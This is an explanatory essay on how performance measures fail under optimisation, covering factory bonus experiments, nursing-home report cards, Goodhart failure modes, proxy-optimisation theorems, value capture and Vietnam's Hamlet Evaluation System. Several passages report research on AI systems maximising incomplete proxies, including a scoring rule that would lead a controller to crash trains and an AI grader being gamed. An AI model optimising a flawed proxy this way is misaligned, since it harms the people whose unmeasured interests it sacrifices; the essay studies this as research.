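To detect effort diversion, researchers need to measure a duty that the employer does not, without the workers noticing. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this at five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who packed or finished clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but checked at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every product and traced each defect to a worker.

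After a baseline period, each worker spent six to eight hours with a bonus and as many hours without one. Half had the bonus first. Workers earned the bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which the researchers set on average 24% above normal output. In one session, the average bonus was about 40% of a day's pay. In the hours without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

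The bonus raised output by about 16% and the defect rate by about 72% compared with the letter alone. Defects were rare, so the plain averages give a better sense of scale: 0.9% of possible defects occurred in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The percentage increase in defects is also less certain than it looks, because about a quarter of the hourly defect rates were zero and the researchers had to add a tiny number to each before taking logarithms. They report that the size of this number made no difference.

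This is clear evidence of diversion, but on the researchers' figures the bonus still increased the number of sound products. Whether a factory would gain overall depends on how serious the defects are, since a crooked label on a clock does little harm but a failed alarm could lead to someone losing their house. The letter also raised output by about 9% over the baseline, with no significant rise in defects when the researchers compared each worker with their own earlier results. Attention alone may therefore achieve part of what a bonus does, with less diversion.

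Among workers usually paid a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and defects by 97%. Among those usually paid by the piece, output rose by less than 4% and defects did not rise significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. The researchers did not assign the usual pay at random, and the two groups worked in different factories, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main one. But it fits the theory, and it suggests that cheap scoring could divert the most effort in jobs that have never had a bonus, where people still do a lot of work that nobody counts.

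### Why other studies found less

Many earlier studies found little or no diversion. Hong and colleagues point out that in most of them the employer could see the unrewarded work. Workers who installed car windscreens at a piece rate, for example, had to replace any faulty ones at their own cost. Two of Hong's co-authors, Tanjim Hossain and John List, had earlier run an experiment in one of the same Chinese factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality. They found that a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality.

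An experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor, which Hong and colleagues also describe, shows how visibility matters within a single task. An economics journal paid its referees to submit their reports on time, and they became much faster. The quality of their advice to the editor, who knew their names, did not suffer, but their anonymous comments to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. An employer may therefore be able to protect an unrewarded duty by checking it occasionally, which is cheaper than finding a measure good enough to pay for.

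The evidence on paying doctors for performance is mixed. Hong and colleagues cite research by Dumont and others that gives the theory some support. They also cite Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, who found that performance pay in health maintenance organisations, American insurers that also organise their members' care, had no noticeable effect on either rewarded or unrewarded care. This is reassuring about those schemes, but it is weak evidence about whether performance pay diverts effort, because a bonus too weak to change the rewarded work will not draw effort away from other work. Performance pay also had no significant effect in hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. James, whom Hong and colleagues also cite, suggested that these hospitals may already have had enough reason to do well on measures of their quality because they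 had to publish them.

### Report cards for nursing homes

Publishing a score can divert effort even when no money is attached. In 2002 the American government began to publish selected quality measures for nursing homes, first in six states and later nationwide. One was the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. The report cards left out most of the roughly 190 points that inspectors already checked. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that quality improved on the reported measures and deteriorated on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they had apparently moved effort from unreported to reported care. Demand also became sensitive to the published measures, which gave homes a financial reason to improve their scores.

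A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, used the inspections of 5,434 homes in the first nine months of 2002. The report cards reached some states before others, so Lu could compare reported and unreported care in homes with and without them. Nonprofit homes responded to the report cards just as strongly as for-profit homes did, although one might expect them to protect the care that families cannot see, since they do not exist to make a profit. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unreported measures.

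Lu warns against concluding that care got worse overall. If the government had chosen the measures that matter most to residents' health, shifting effort towards them might have been a good use of limited resources. In the model, this depends on how *B1* compares with *B2*, and neither inspection records nor report cards contain that information. The study therefore supports the claim that effort on unmeasured goods falls, but it does not show how much residents lost.

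Nursing homes also time their effort to inspections. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on American homes, found that they improved strongly on several core aspects of care around an inspection and lost nearly all of that improvement as soon as the inspection ended. The inspectors' ratings still helped predict which homes were better, so a score can be useful for comparing homes even though it exaggerates the quality of all of them.

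### Separating duties and choosing managers

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, instead of lowering the bonus, a company can give the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another. The call centre could pay one team a bonus for answering calls and another a fixed wage for follow-up, so that nobody would have a reason to neglect follow-up to answer more calls. But some duties cannot be separated. The employee who answers a call must also be the one who is patient with the caller, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge the same problem for speed and care in factory work.

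An employer could instead spend more on measuring the tasks its staff are more tempted to shirk. Li and Yang (2018) reach this conclusion in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, where the company chooses which aspects of performance to assess. Their motivating case is speech-analysis software in call centres. This is good advice, and the reverse of measuring whatever is cheapest. But they assume that the cost of a rating depends only on how much information it carries, so a rating of warmth would cost no more than an equally detailed rating of speed. The worry about cheap measurement assumes that the cost also depends on what is being rated.

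A less obvious remedy is to hire people who care more than the employer does about the badly measured work. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, consider a manager who divides a budget between two goals, where the company can measure progress well on one and badly on the other. The manager knows more than the company about where money would do the most good. A strong bonus on the well-measured goal encourages the manager to use that knowledge, but it also draws too much money to that goal. A bonus on the badly measured goal would not fix this, because the manager would spend on whatever raised the score.

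Chaigneau and Sahuguet give the example of a product manager who can either reduce costs, which are easy to measure, or improve quality, which is not. The company should appoint someone who cares more about quality than it does and pay that person a large bonus for cutting costs. The manager's concern for quality then keeps the cuts from going too far. Holmstrom and Milgrom would have weakened the bonus, but here the company can make it stronger than it would for a manager who shared its priorities. A manager who shares the company's priorities is better if the manager knows nothing the company does not, or if the measures are either perfect or worthless.

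In this model, when a company gets a better measure of a goal, it has less need for managers who care about that goal for its own sake, and its culture shifts away from the goal. This is worrying if AI makes more things measurable. A care home with a good kindness score might put less weight on kindness when hiring. If the staff then learned to game the score, fewer of them would be kind regardless of it.

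Nobody has yet tested whether companies gain by choosing managers in this way. In the model, the company picks a manager's preferences directly, but real applicants have good reason to claim whatever preferences it wants. The nonprofit homes Lu studied also suggest that a charitable purpose alone does not protect unmeasured work, although a home's legal status reveals little about what its managers care about. A company also has to know that it is neglecting some work before it will look for a manager to defend that work. The company in the worked example gave follow-up no value, so it would see no reason to hire such a manager.

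## In what ways does a measure fail when an organisation optimises it?

A bonus tied to a score can divert effort even when the score stays accurate. Often the score also stops tracking its goal, in one of four ways that Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial form requires people to game the score, so a rule against cheating won't prevent the other three, which can spoil a measure even when everyone in the organisation is honest.

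### Picking the lucky

Regressional failure happens when an organisation selects by a score that contains noise. A high score usually reflects both real quality and good luck, so choosing the highest scores partly selects for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic form of failure and argue that it is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Suppose a company runs 200 dental clinics and scores each one on patient care. The score is true quality plus noise, the two are independent, and both follow bell curves. Measured from the average, a clinic's expected quality is:

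expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, a clinic that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality only 1.5 points above average. If the company tells every clinic to copy the top-scoring one, they will copy some habits that had nothing to do with good care. The top-scoring clinic will probably score lower next year even if its care is just as good.

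Repeated scoring reduces random error. If the company scores each clinic four times and the errors are independent, the noise in the average has a quarter of the variance of the noise in a single score, and an average score of 3 indicates a quality of 2.4. But repetition cannot remove a consistent error, such as the one made by software that always marks down one regional accent.

With noise of this kind, choosing the top scorer still beats choosing at random. That may not hold if the score is occasionally very wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) mathematically links Goodhart's law to the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. If the clinics' scores are exact except for a recording fault that adds 20 points to one of them, that clinic comes top. Since the fault could have affected any clinic, the company does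 no better than if it had chosen at random.

### Leaving the normal range

Extremal failure happens when an organisation pushes a score beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Say a hospital's records, which cover nights with two to six checks per patient, show that patients fall less often when nurses check on them more. The hospital makes the number of checks a target, and the wards compete until some reach fifteen a night. Patients now barely sleep, and tired, confused patients fall more often. The nurses made every check and recorded it truthfully, but the old records could not show the effect of fifteen checks a night.

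Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for such failures. An analyst may have used too simple a rule, such as a straight line for a curved relationship, which did no harm until the score moved outside its usual range. Or a different process may take over, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. More data from ordinary conditions would not show where either problem begins.

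Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers who train general-purpose AI systems cannot locate this breaking point in advance. The hospital has an easier task because it can raise the number of checks slowly and count falls as it goes. It would lose that advantage if the checks put at risk something it did not count, such as whether patients feel that anyone knows them.

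### Treating the symptom

Causal failure happens when an organisation changes a score without changing what used to produce it. For example, a university notices that students who often visit the library tend to finish their degrees, so it requires two visits a week. Visits go up, but the completion rate doesn't change, because motivation had led students both to visit the library and to finish their degrees, and the requirement didn't make them more motivated.

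An organisation can also break a link between the goal and the score. Suppose a housing association measures damp by counting phone calls about it, which is a fair guide because tenants ring when their walls are wet. It then moves reporting to an online form that many older tenants cannot use. Calls fall but the walls stay wet, so the number of calls is now a poor guide to damp. The association may have introduced the form only to save money.

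Acting on a cause shared by the measure and the goal is more promising. If the university gave poorer students grants so that they could drop their evening jobs, they might visit the library more and finish more often. Library visits could still become a weaker guide to who will finish. Causal failure can happen even when an organisation understands how things work. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator builds many windmills on a windy site, and the windmills slow the wind.

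### Paying for rats

Adversarial failure happens when people with other aims respond to the score. Sometimes the organisation creates those aims by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, perhaps untrue, in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar historical case. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared the plague, paid for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent per tail instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails ran about the city, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. After the scheme ended, people released the worthless rats and the rat population surged.

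People may also exploit a score when nobody has offered them a reward for it. Suppose a council uses software to rank bids for contracts, and the software slightly overrates bids that mention apprenticeships. A consultancy notices and mentions apprenticeships in every bid it writes. The council never set the consultancy a target, but many of the top-ranked bids now come from the consultancy's clients. Manheim and Garrabrant link this kind of case to Campbell's law. Even a small flaw can be enough to distort the ranking, because the consultancy works on the part of the score that is unrelated to the council's goal.

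### How more measurement affects each form

AI lets organisations score people more often, in finer detail and across more of their work. The likely effects differ for each form of failure. The entries below are deductions from the mechanisms, not experimental results.

| Form | More frequent scores | Finer detail | Wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Better, because random errors average out | Worse if managers act on tiny differences | More candidates, so more luck in the top score |
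| Extremal | Worse if staff can push the score up faster | Little help, because ordinary data do not describe extremes | Worse if software scores cases unlike those in its tests |
| Causal | No help, because a precise correlation still does not identify a cause | Better if the detail reveals the cause | Little effect |
| Adversarial | Mixed: staff learn sooner what pays, but cannot save their effort for inspection day | Worse if staff can see which words earn marks | Mixed: fewer unmeasured places to hide a problem, but more people looking for tricks |

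AI measurement helps most clearly with random error, which is also the easiest failure for a manager to see, because noisy scores jump about from month to month. Once the software has smoothed the scores, they may look trustworthy in every other respect too.

### When is pursuing a proxy worse than doing nothing?

An organisation can still end up better off by optimising a measure that fails in any of these ways. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) looks for conditions under which optimisation does not bring an improvement. The paper is about AI systems, but its mathematics applies to anyone who maximises an incomplete proxy.

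In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people value several attributes of the world, such as safety and companionship in a care home. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The proxy includes only some attributes, and an optimiser raises it as far as resources allow. They prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum.

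If the process settled while companionship was still above its floor, the home could cut companionship slightly and use the freed resources to improve safety. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum. The process can therefore settle only when companionship is at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the attribute missing from the proxy might matter very little.

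According to a second theorem, optimising the proxy can do enough harm to push the total value below any given level, if two conditions hold. First, going too far in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, a property that mathematicians express by calling a certain set of states compact. Second, the lowest possible value of some attribute missing from the proxy must be low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts both proofs but doubts that compactness explains when proxies do harm. His example has two goods, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. The true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the limit on resources is:

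2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each extra unit of either good therefore takes twice as many resources as the unit before. Let *x* be the care home's safety and *y* its companionship. The highest total the home can reach is 6.64, with *x* and *y* both at about 3.32. If it maximises safety alone, safety reaches 4.25 but companionship is 0, so the total is only 4.25.

The home's starting point determines whether that is worse than doing nothing. The table shows a home that starts with 3 units of each, uses up its spare resources first, and then gives up companionship one unit at a time.

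| Safety | Companionship | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The total rises at first, which could persuade the managers that their target works. By the end, the home gives up one unit of companionship for 0.08 units of safety. In a worse home that starts with 2 units of each, pursuing safety as far as possible still raises the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25. But the total would have been 6 if the home had stopped after using its spare resources, with 4 units of safety and 2 of companionship.

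The worse home gains only because companionship cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −5, perhaps because residents came to fear the staff, safety would reach 4.32 and the total would be −0.68. The second theorem describes this kind of harm, and Neth's first objection is that real minimums may not be so low. His other objection is that compactness rules out any scale of value with a lowest point. If the totals above were converted into scores between 0 and 1, with the outcomes ranked in the same order, the better home would still lose by maximising safety, but compactness would no longer hold.

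Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every achievable state with the highest true value, at least one good missing from the proxy is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best result.
- **Actual Balance:** some missing good is above its floor today, and every achievable state that puts it at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

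Both care homes satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the better one satisfies Actual Balance. With equal amounts of the two goods, the dividing line is about 2.12 of each. Neth's own example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Making each paper a little less significant can be worthwhile if the department publishes many more, but if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers makes up for the loss.

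Defenders of measurement can accept all of this and still favour a target where the unmeasured quality was already poor. If the old supervisor let rude employees carry on for years, the call centre's employees have less patience to lose. The argument against the target is much stronger in an institution that was already doing well at something nobody counted, though such an institution may have no figures to show it.

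Neth also offers a way to decide when a better measure is worth its price. In the example, the best total exceeds the total from maximising safety by 2.39 units, so finding out how to pursue the true value is worth up to that much. If AI brings the cost of measuring companionship below 2.39 units, the home should pay for it, provided the measure is valid.

A proxy that covers every attribute can still be dangerous if it is wrong about a few cases. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A scoring rule that gives the first three the same values but gives the collision 1.0 is right in 75% of cases, yet a controller who maximises it will crash the trains. With a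 thousand settings, a rule could be right in 99.9% of cases and have the same result. Cross and colleagues prove that when no outcome is perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong setting will accept some disastrous rule, though they do not show that such rules are common. An AI grader's high rate of agreement with human markers is therefore less reassuring once people start searching for whatever it scores highest.

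### Predictions about people who adapt

Charles Goodhart returned to his law nearly fifty years after his remark in Sydney. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a statistician who builds a prediction model from historical data that nobody had manipulated, then publishes it. Later subjects can, with some effort or expense, alter their own data to get a more favourable prediction.

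Suppose an employer predicts applicants' performance from two items on their application forms, giving the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. Exaggerating an item by *a* units takes *a²* / 2 points' worth of time and worry. Applicants exaggerate each item until the added time and worry of going further would outweigh the points gained. They exaggerate the first item by 2 units, which adds 4 points to the prediction, and the second by 1 unit, which adds 1 point. Doubling an item's weight therefore quadruples the error from exaggeration.

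Here the employer can correct the predictions by subtracting 5 points from everybody. (If the effort required depended on the percentage by which people exaggerate, the employer would have to reduce the weights instead.) After the correction, applicants gain nothing by exaggerating, but any who stopped would be rated 5 points too low. Each therefore spends 2.5 units of effort to stay level with the rest. The employer spends none of this effort, so it has little reason to consider it when designing the model.

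Hennessy and Goodhart generalise the correction. The statistician works out how people would alter their data in response to each possible set of weights, makes those alterations in the historical records, and chooses the weights that then predict best. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) develops a similar method for decision rules that everyone knows, and Hennessy and Goodhart say it includes a real-world experiment. Their own method requires the statistician to know how hard people find it to manipulate their data, and the main model assumes everyone finds it equally hard. They cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which people differ in this respect and some bias always remains. In practice, that bias might favour applicants who have few scruples or can pay for coaching.

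Statisticians usually test a prediction model by holding back some of the historical data and seeing how well the model predicts them. Hennessy and Goodhart warn that this test does not detect whether people will alter their data once the model is in use. Nobody had a reason to alter the historical data, including the part held back.

In the model, altering the data never improves the real outcome, so the model probably overestimates the waste in some settings. For example, an applicant who takes a training course to look better on the form may also learn something.

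### From one optimiser to a whole institution

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the eventual outcome when a single optimiser has full control, but not how long it takes to get there. Neth acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic interaction. He also notes that a lack of control might prevent the harm, though he thinks it unwise to rely on that. In a real care home, nurses may keep sitting with lonely residents whatever the target, and relatives may visit and complain. The multitask pay model also predicts a limited loss, and in the Chinese factories defects stayed rare even with the bonus, though it lasted only a few hours.

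The account of "proxy failure" by John and colleagues suits institutions better, because it applies even without full control or an intention to cheat. They argue that a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when people or practices face consequences that depend on the proxy, and there are ways to raise it that are partly independent of the goal. If a company closed its lowest-scoring branches every year and copied the habits of the rest, habits that raise the score would spread over time, even if no employee tried to game it. John and colleagues find the same pattern in peacocks' tails and in drug addiction, where a drug acts directly on the brain's signals of value.

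They acknowledge that their link between complexity and failure still needs rigorous testing, and that other forces can hold back the pressure they describe. A business whose internal targets stray too far from profit, for instance, may go bankrupt. Where the pressure continues, it can produce what they call a proxy treadmill, in which people find easier ways to raise the score, the authority demands a higher score or adds new criteria, and people adapt again. This can make it hard for one institution to stop alone. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy.

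The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. One reply pointed out that people's rules of thumb also rely on proxies but do not fail through feedback, possibly because the goals of those involved are aligned. This is a good reason to doubt that every proxy is under the same pressure, but it does not address failures caused by luck or by scores outside their normal range, which can happen without a conflict of goals. Another reply disputed two of the biological examples. A third described "predatory proxies that devour the goal itself" in universities and argued that the article was too mild about them.

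Cheap measurement may also make institutions more like the single optimiser in the theorem. A head office that receives a quarterly return from each care home cannot tell that a nurse spends half an hour every evening talking with a resident who has no visitors. If software logs every minute, a manager can find that half hour by the next morning and move the nurse to work that is included in the measure.

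## Why do organisations come to prefer what can be counted?

Head-office managers who move the nurse to measured work may know and care that half an hour of conversation does a lonely resident good. They may still run their homes by the minute log because they can add it up, compare it across forty homes and show it to an auditor. After a few years, some of them may also stop asking what the minutes were for. Historians and sociologists have mostly studied why large organisations need such figures, while philosophers and accounting researchers have studied how people come to care about a figure for its own sake.

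### The forest as a number

Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, explains legibility through the scientific forestry that Prussia and Saxony developed in the late eighteenth century. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, foresters reduced the forest to one number, its timber yield. They then replaced old mixed woods with rows of Norway spruce, so that the real forest came to resemble the simple one in their tables. The first crop was very successful, but production from the second fell by 20% to 30% because the clearance had destroyed a complex community of fungi, insects, mammals and plants, according to *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*. A spruce can take most of a century to reach felling size, so the foresters who planned the first crop did not live to see the losses.

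Scott uses the Greek word *métis* for practical knowledge that people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. His examples include villagers' knowledge of their forests' ecology and the skills of keeping bees and growing mangoes. Formal plans depend on such knowledge more than planners realise, which is why employees can bring a workplace to a halt by following its rules exactly. In the care home, the nurse may have learned that one resident goes quiet a day before an infection shows. The log has no column for this, so when the head office moves the nurse, it loses the warning without knowing it.

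Scott thought that simplification led to disasters such as Soviet collectivisation only when combined with planners who had great faith in redesigning society scientifically, an authoritarian state that could impose the plan, and a population too weak to resist. The commentary *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) calls his position anti-authoritarian, not anti-scientific. An energy company that grades calls has customers who can leave and staff who can resign, so collectivisation is a poor guide to what its bonus scheme will do. Scott also chose his cases because they failed, as his subtitle makes clear, so they cannot show how often simplification goes wrong. The forest example supports a narrower point, that planners can destroy knowledge they did not know they were using.

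### Numbers for strangers and sceptics

Large organisations often choose a poorer measure because distant staff can use it. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). The English once measured land in hides, a hide being the amount needed to support an average family. Nguyen explains that a king who gave each soldier a hide would give each a living, while ten acres might be a good farm in a river valley and nearly worthless in a desert. But only local people could tell how big a hide was in a given place. Governments that wanted to run things from the centre moved to acres because any clerk could work with them.

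Student grades work the same way. A teacher can write different comments for a future nurse and a future lawyer, but an admissions officer cannot sort ten thousand comments. With grade averages, the officer can rank every applicant in a spreadsheet and automatically reject those below a cut-off. Nguyen cites research by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who found that American schools standardised grades largely to suit administrators and employers.

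Firms with excellent statisticians are also drawn to simple figures. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports what people in industry said about surrogate indices, which combine early signs to predict a long-term result. Participants saw the appeal of flexible models with many variables, because these make the statistical assumptions more plausible. But their colleagues needed to know why an index had moved, and they lost trust in an index that nobody could explain. This caution is reasonable, since mistakes can go unnoticed in a model that nobody understands, but it also favours measures that a manager can explain in a meeting.

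Porter's best-known argument is that officials adopt strict numerical rules to defend themselves against distrust. French state engineers belonged to a prestigious corps and could rely largely on their own judgement, even when they calculated costs and benefits. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams and waterways against railways, power companies and rival agencies, and it adopted increasingly strict rules for the same calculations. A formula protects officials because anyone who accuses them of bias has to find a fault in the sums. If Porter is right, organisations will be keenest on numbers where outsiders trust them least, whether or not the numbers are good. For example, a care-home company recovering from a scandal might buy a kindness score even if its managers privately doubt it.

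### What rankings did to law schools

American law schools used to pursue different missions. Some concentrated on research, some trained corporate lawyers, and others served poor communities nearby. Then the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank them, mainly by the grades and admission-test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects in *Engines of Anxiety*, which Nguyen summarises. A school that stuck to an unusual mission fell in the rankings, and its donations and applications dropped sharply. Most schools eventually gave up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the ranking formula.

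Incentives are enough to explain what the schools did. A dean could despise the rankings and still have to follow them, much as the employee in the multitask pay model neglects follow-up without thinking it worthless. Applicants, however, may have changed what they valued. They had often chosen a school by reading about its mission, visiting it and asking themselves what they wanted from a legal career. Espeland and Sauder studied applicants' online discussions and concluded that most now seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. This is harder to establish than the change in the schools, because employers also look at rankings and an applicant who writes only about rank may be thinking about jobs.

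### When the metric becomes the value

Nguyen calls what happened to the applicants value capture. A person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still developing encounters a simplified version of those values, often a number, in their surroundings. This version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their situation. His opening example is a couple on a long European holiday who refused to go to the opera with a friend because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

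People whose values have been captured by a metric may not notice any change. An academic may still sincerely say they care about truth, yet judge every article by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric has replaced the standard the person uses to apply the value, while the value they report stays the same. If he is right, a staff survey could find that everyone in a call centre still believes in good service, even though they have all begun to judge their own work by the software's scores.

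Nguyen offers two explanations for the appeal of numbers. One is cognitive fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to accept a claim when it is familiar or printed in a clearer font, and numbers are familiar to everyone. The other is that a standard metric makes it easy to justify oneself to others. Neither explanation requires a reward. He cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, though no money or other concrete benefit depended on it. But prestige is also a benefit, so self-interest may explain part of their response.

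Nguyen thinks value capture is harmful because people flourish when they can adjust their values in the light of experience. Trying to climb ever harder rock faces made him miserable, so he began to aim for elegant movement instead and enjoyed climbing again. People cannot adjust a law-school ranking in this way, because it is useful to institutions only if it stays the same for everyone. He does not claim that value capture is always wrong. Many people buy a fitness tracker because they want it to motivate them. Neth agrees that proxies distort values but points out that they let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. Nguyen accepts this kind of use if people regularly ask whether the proxy still serves them, and abandon it when it does not. Asking this is much harder for an organisation whose contracts, budgets and promotions all depend on the same figure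 than for someone who has counted steps for a few months.

His book *The Score*, published in January 2026, applies the argument to AI. Institutions limit what data they collect, and software trained on those data is likely to inherit the limits, according to University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026). For example, a program that predicts student success from graduation rates leaves out curiosity and creativity. This concern applies most to software that learns from existing records. A language model that reads students' essays could at least look for curiosity, but only if it were prompted to.

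### Mistaking the measure for the strategy

In *Lost in Translation*, the accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) study a similar change in managers. They call it surrogation, which means acting as though a measure were the strategy it represents. For example, managers at a company that wants satisfied customers might make decisions as if survey scores were the satisfaction itself. In two experiments that varied how managers were paid, surrogation was more common when pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

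*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), a follow-up by the same team, found that managers surrogated less when they had chosen the strategy themselves. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help, so consulting managers may be less effective than letting them choose. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that flexible measurement systems reduced surrogation when business conditions were changing quickly and when one investment meant giving up another.

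Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people online to read a short case and make decisions as managers. Akinyele randomly varied whether the company in the case had a controlling or a flexible culture, and whether participants received fixed or performance pay. They earned $2.50 for taking part and up to $9 in total. Performance pay increased surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the strategy, while culture made no significant difference. But reading about a culture for a few minutes is a weak substitute for working in one. And because earnings depended partly on decisions, some participants may have understood that the measure was not the strategy and chosen what paid more.

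Evidence from people without a bonus would help to separate confusion from self-interest. Roland Berger's *Making your numbers*, a consultancy's article about Tayler's research, reports that people focus on a number once they know somebody is collecting it, even if no incentive depends on it. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2022) scanned people's brains as they thought about measures and objectives. The difference in brain activity between the two resembled the known difference between concrete and abstract words. Greater activity and slower responses went with less surrogation (treating a measure as if it were the strategy), which suggests keeping the strategy in mind takes effort.

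A manager who receives forty scores in one morning has little time to think about what each one stands for. But cheap AI scoring also lets a company track one goal in several ways, which is the remedy with the most direct support in the first experiments. Wells Fargo took this approach after its false-accounts scandal and now uses various customer-focused metrics, according to NC State's *preventing metrics from replacing your strategy*.

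### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no moving front line to show who was winning, so they counted enemy dead. This gave units a reason to exaggerate and to report dead civilians as enemy soldiers. In a later survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, most of the generals who replied said that units often inflated the count. Even an accurate count would not have shown whether villagers supported the South Vietnamese government. Yankelovich had this kind of omission in mind when he named the McNamara fallacy.

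The Hamlet Evaluation System was a serious attempt to measure more than deaths. The American mission introduced it in January 1967 at the request of Defence Secretary Robert McNamara. Each month, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet, or small settlement, from A to E on 18 indicators. These covered guerrilla activity and local defence, but also schools, health care, welfare and public works. Hamlets under communist control had a separate category. Advisers also reported problems such as corrupt officials and bad drinking water. Staff in the provinces reviewed the forms, and a computer in Saigon compiled them.

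The army commissioned a study of how well this worked. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) interviewed the advisers in 40 districts. The advisers spent an average of about 12 hours a month completing the forms, though one spent 45 minutes and another 40 hours. Most relied on their own knowledge and on the Vietnamese district chief. Only 18 of the 40 had any language training, and a third of the advisers for whom figures were available visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets.

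Vietnamese students also interviewed 543 villagers and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers converted the answers into grades, and their analysts made another set from the same interviews. The table shows each set's correlation with the advisers' grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Source of the comparison grades | All topics | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
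| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | not available | not available |

Advisers and villagers came within one grade of each other in 69% of hamlets, only slightly more than the 67% that Pool and his co-authors expected by chance. Their grades for how well the government managed the hamlet had a correlation of zero. The villagers' grades were rough, which would lower any correlation, and the interviewers could not enter the most dangerous hamlets. Advisers agreed more closely with hamlet chiefs, but this may be partly circular, since 18 advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources.

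Advisers complained that the form had no place to record people's loyalty to the government, which was a large part of what the war was about. It also favoured official programmes. If a hamlet had a good Catholic school or a thriving market, its adviser would not know how to count it. Several advisers remarked that many parts of the United States would struggle to earn an A for development.

Even so, Pool and colleagues judged the system "basically sound" and recommended keeping it. They considered it reasonably reliable for security trends and found no sign that advisers raised their grades during a tour. Advisers graded more generously than villagers, by more than one grade in 29% of hamlets, but the researchers thought the advisers might sometimes have known better. Superiors said they did not judge advisers by their hamlets' progress, and only two of the 40 advisers reported pressure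 from Vietnamese officials over grades. Some advisers liked the monthly report because it made them keep up with non-military matters. The researchers claimed only that the grades were reliable, not that they were valid, since nobody had an independent measure of whether a hamlet was truly pacified. They also warned against using the grades to assess advisers as the system became more prominent, for much the same reason Campbell gave a few years later.

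The officers nearest the hamlets had little use for the grades. District advisers already knew what they had written, and most provincial advisers wanted a quarterly report instead of a monthly one. This fits Porter's account, in which numbers are mainly useful to people far away.

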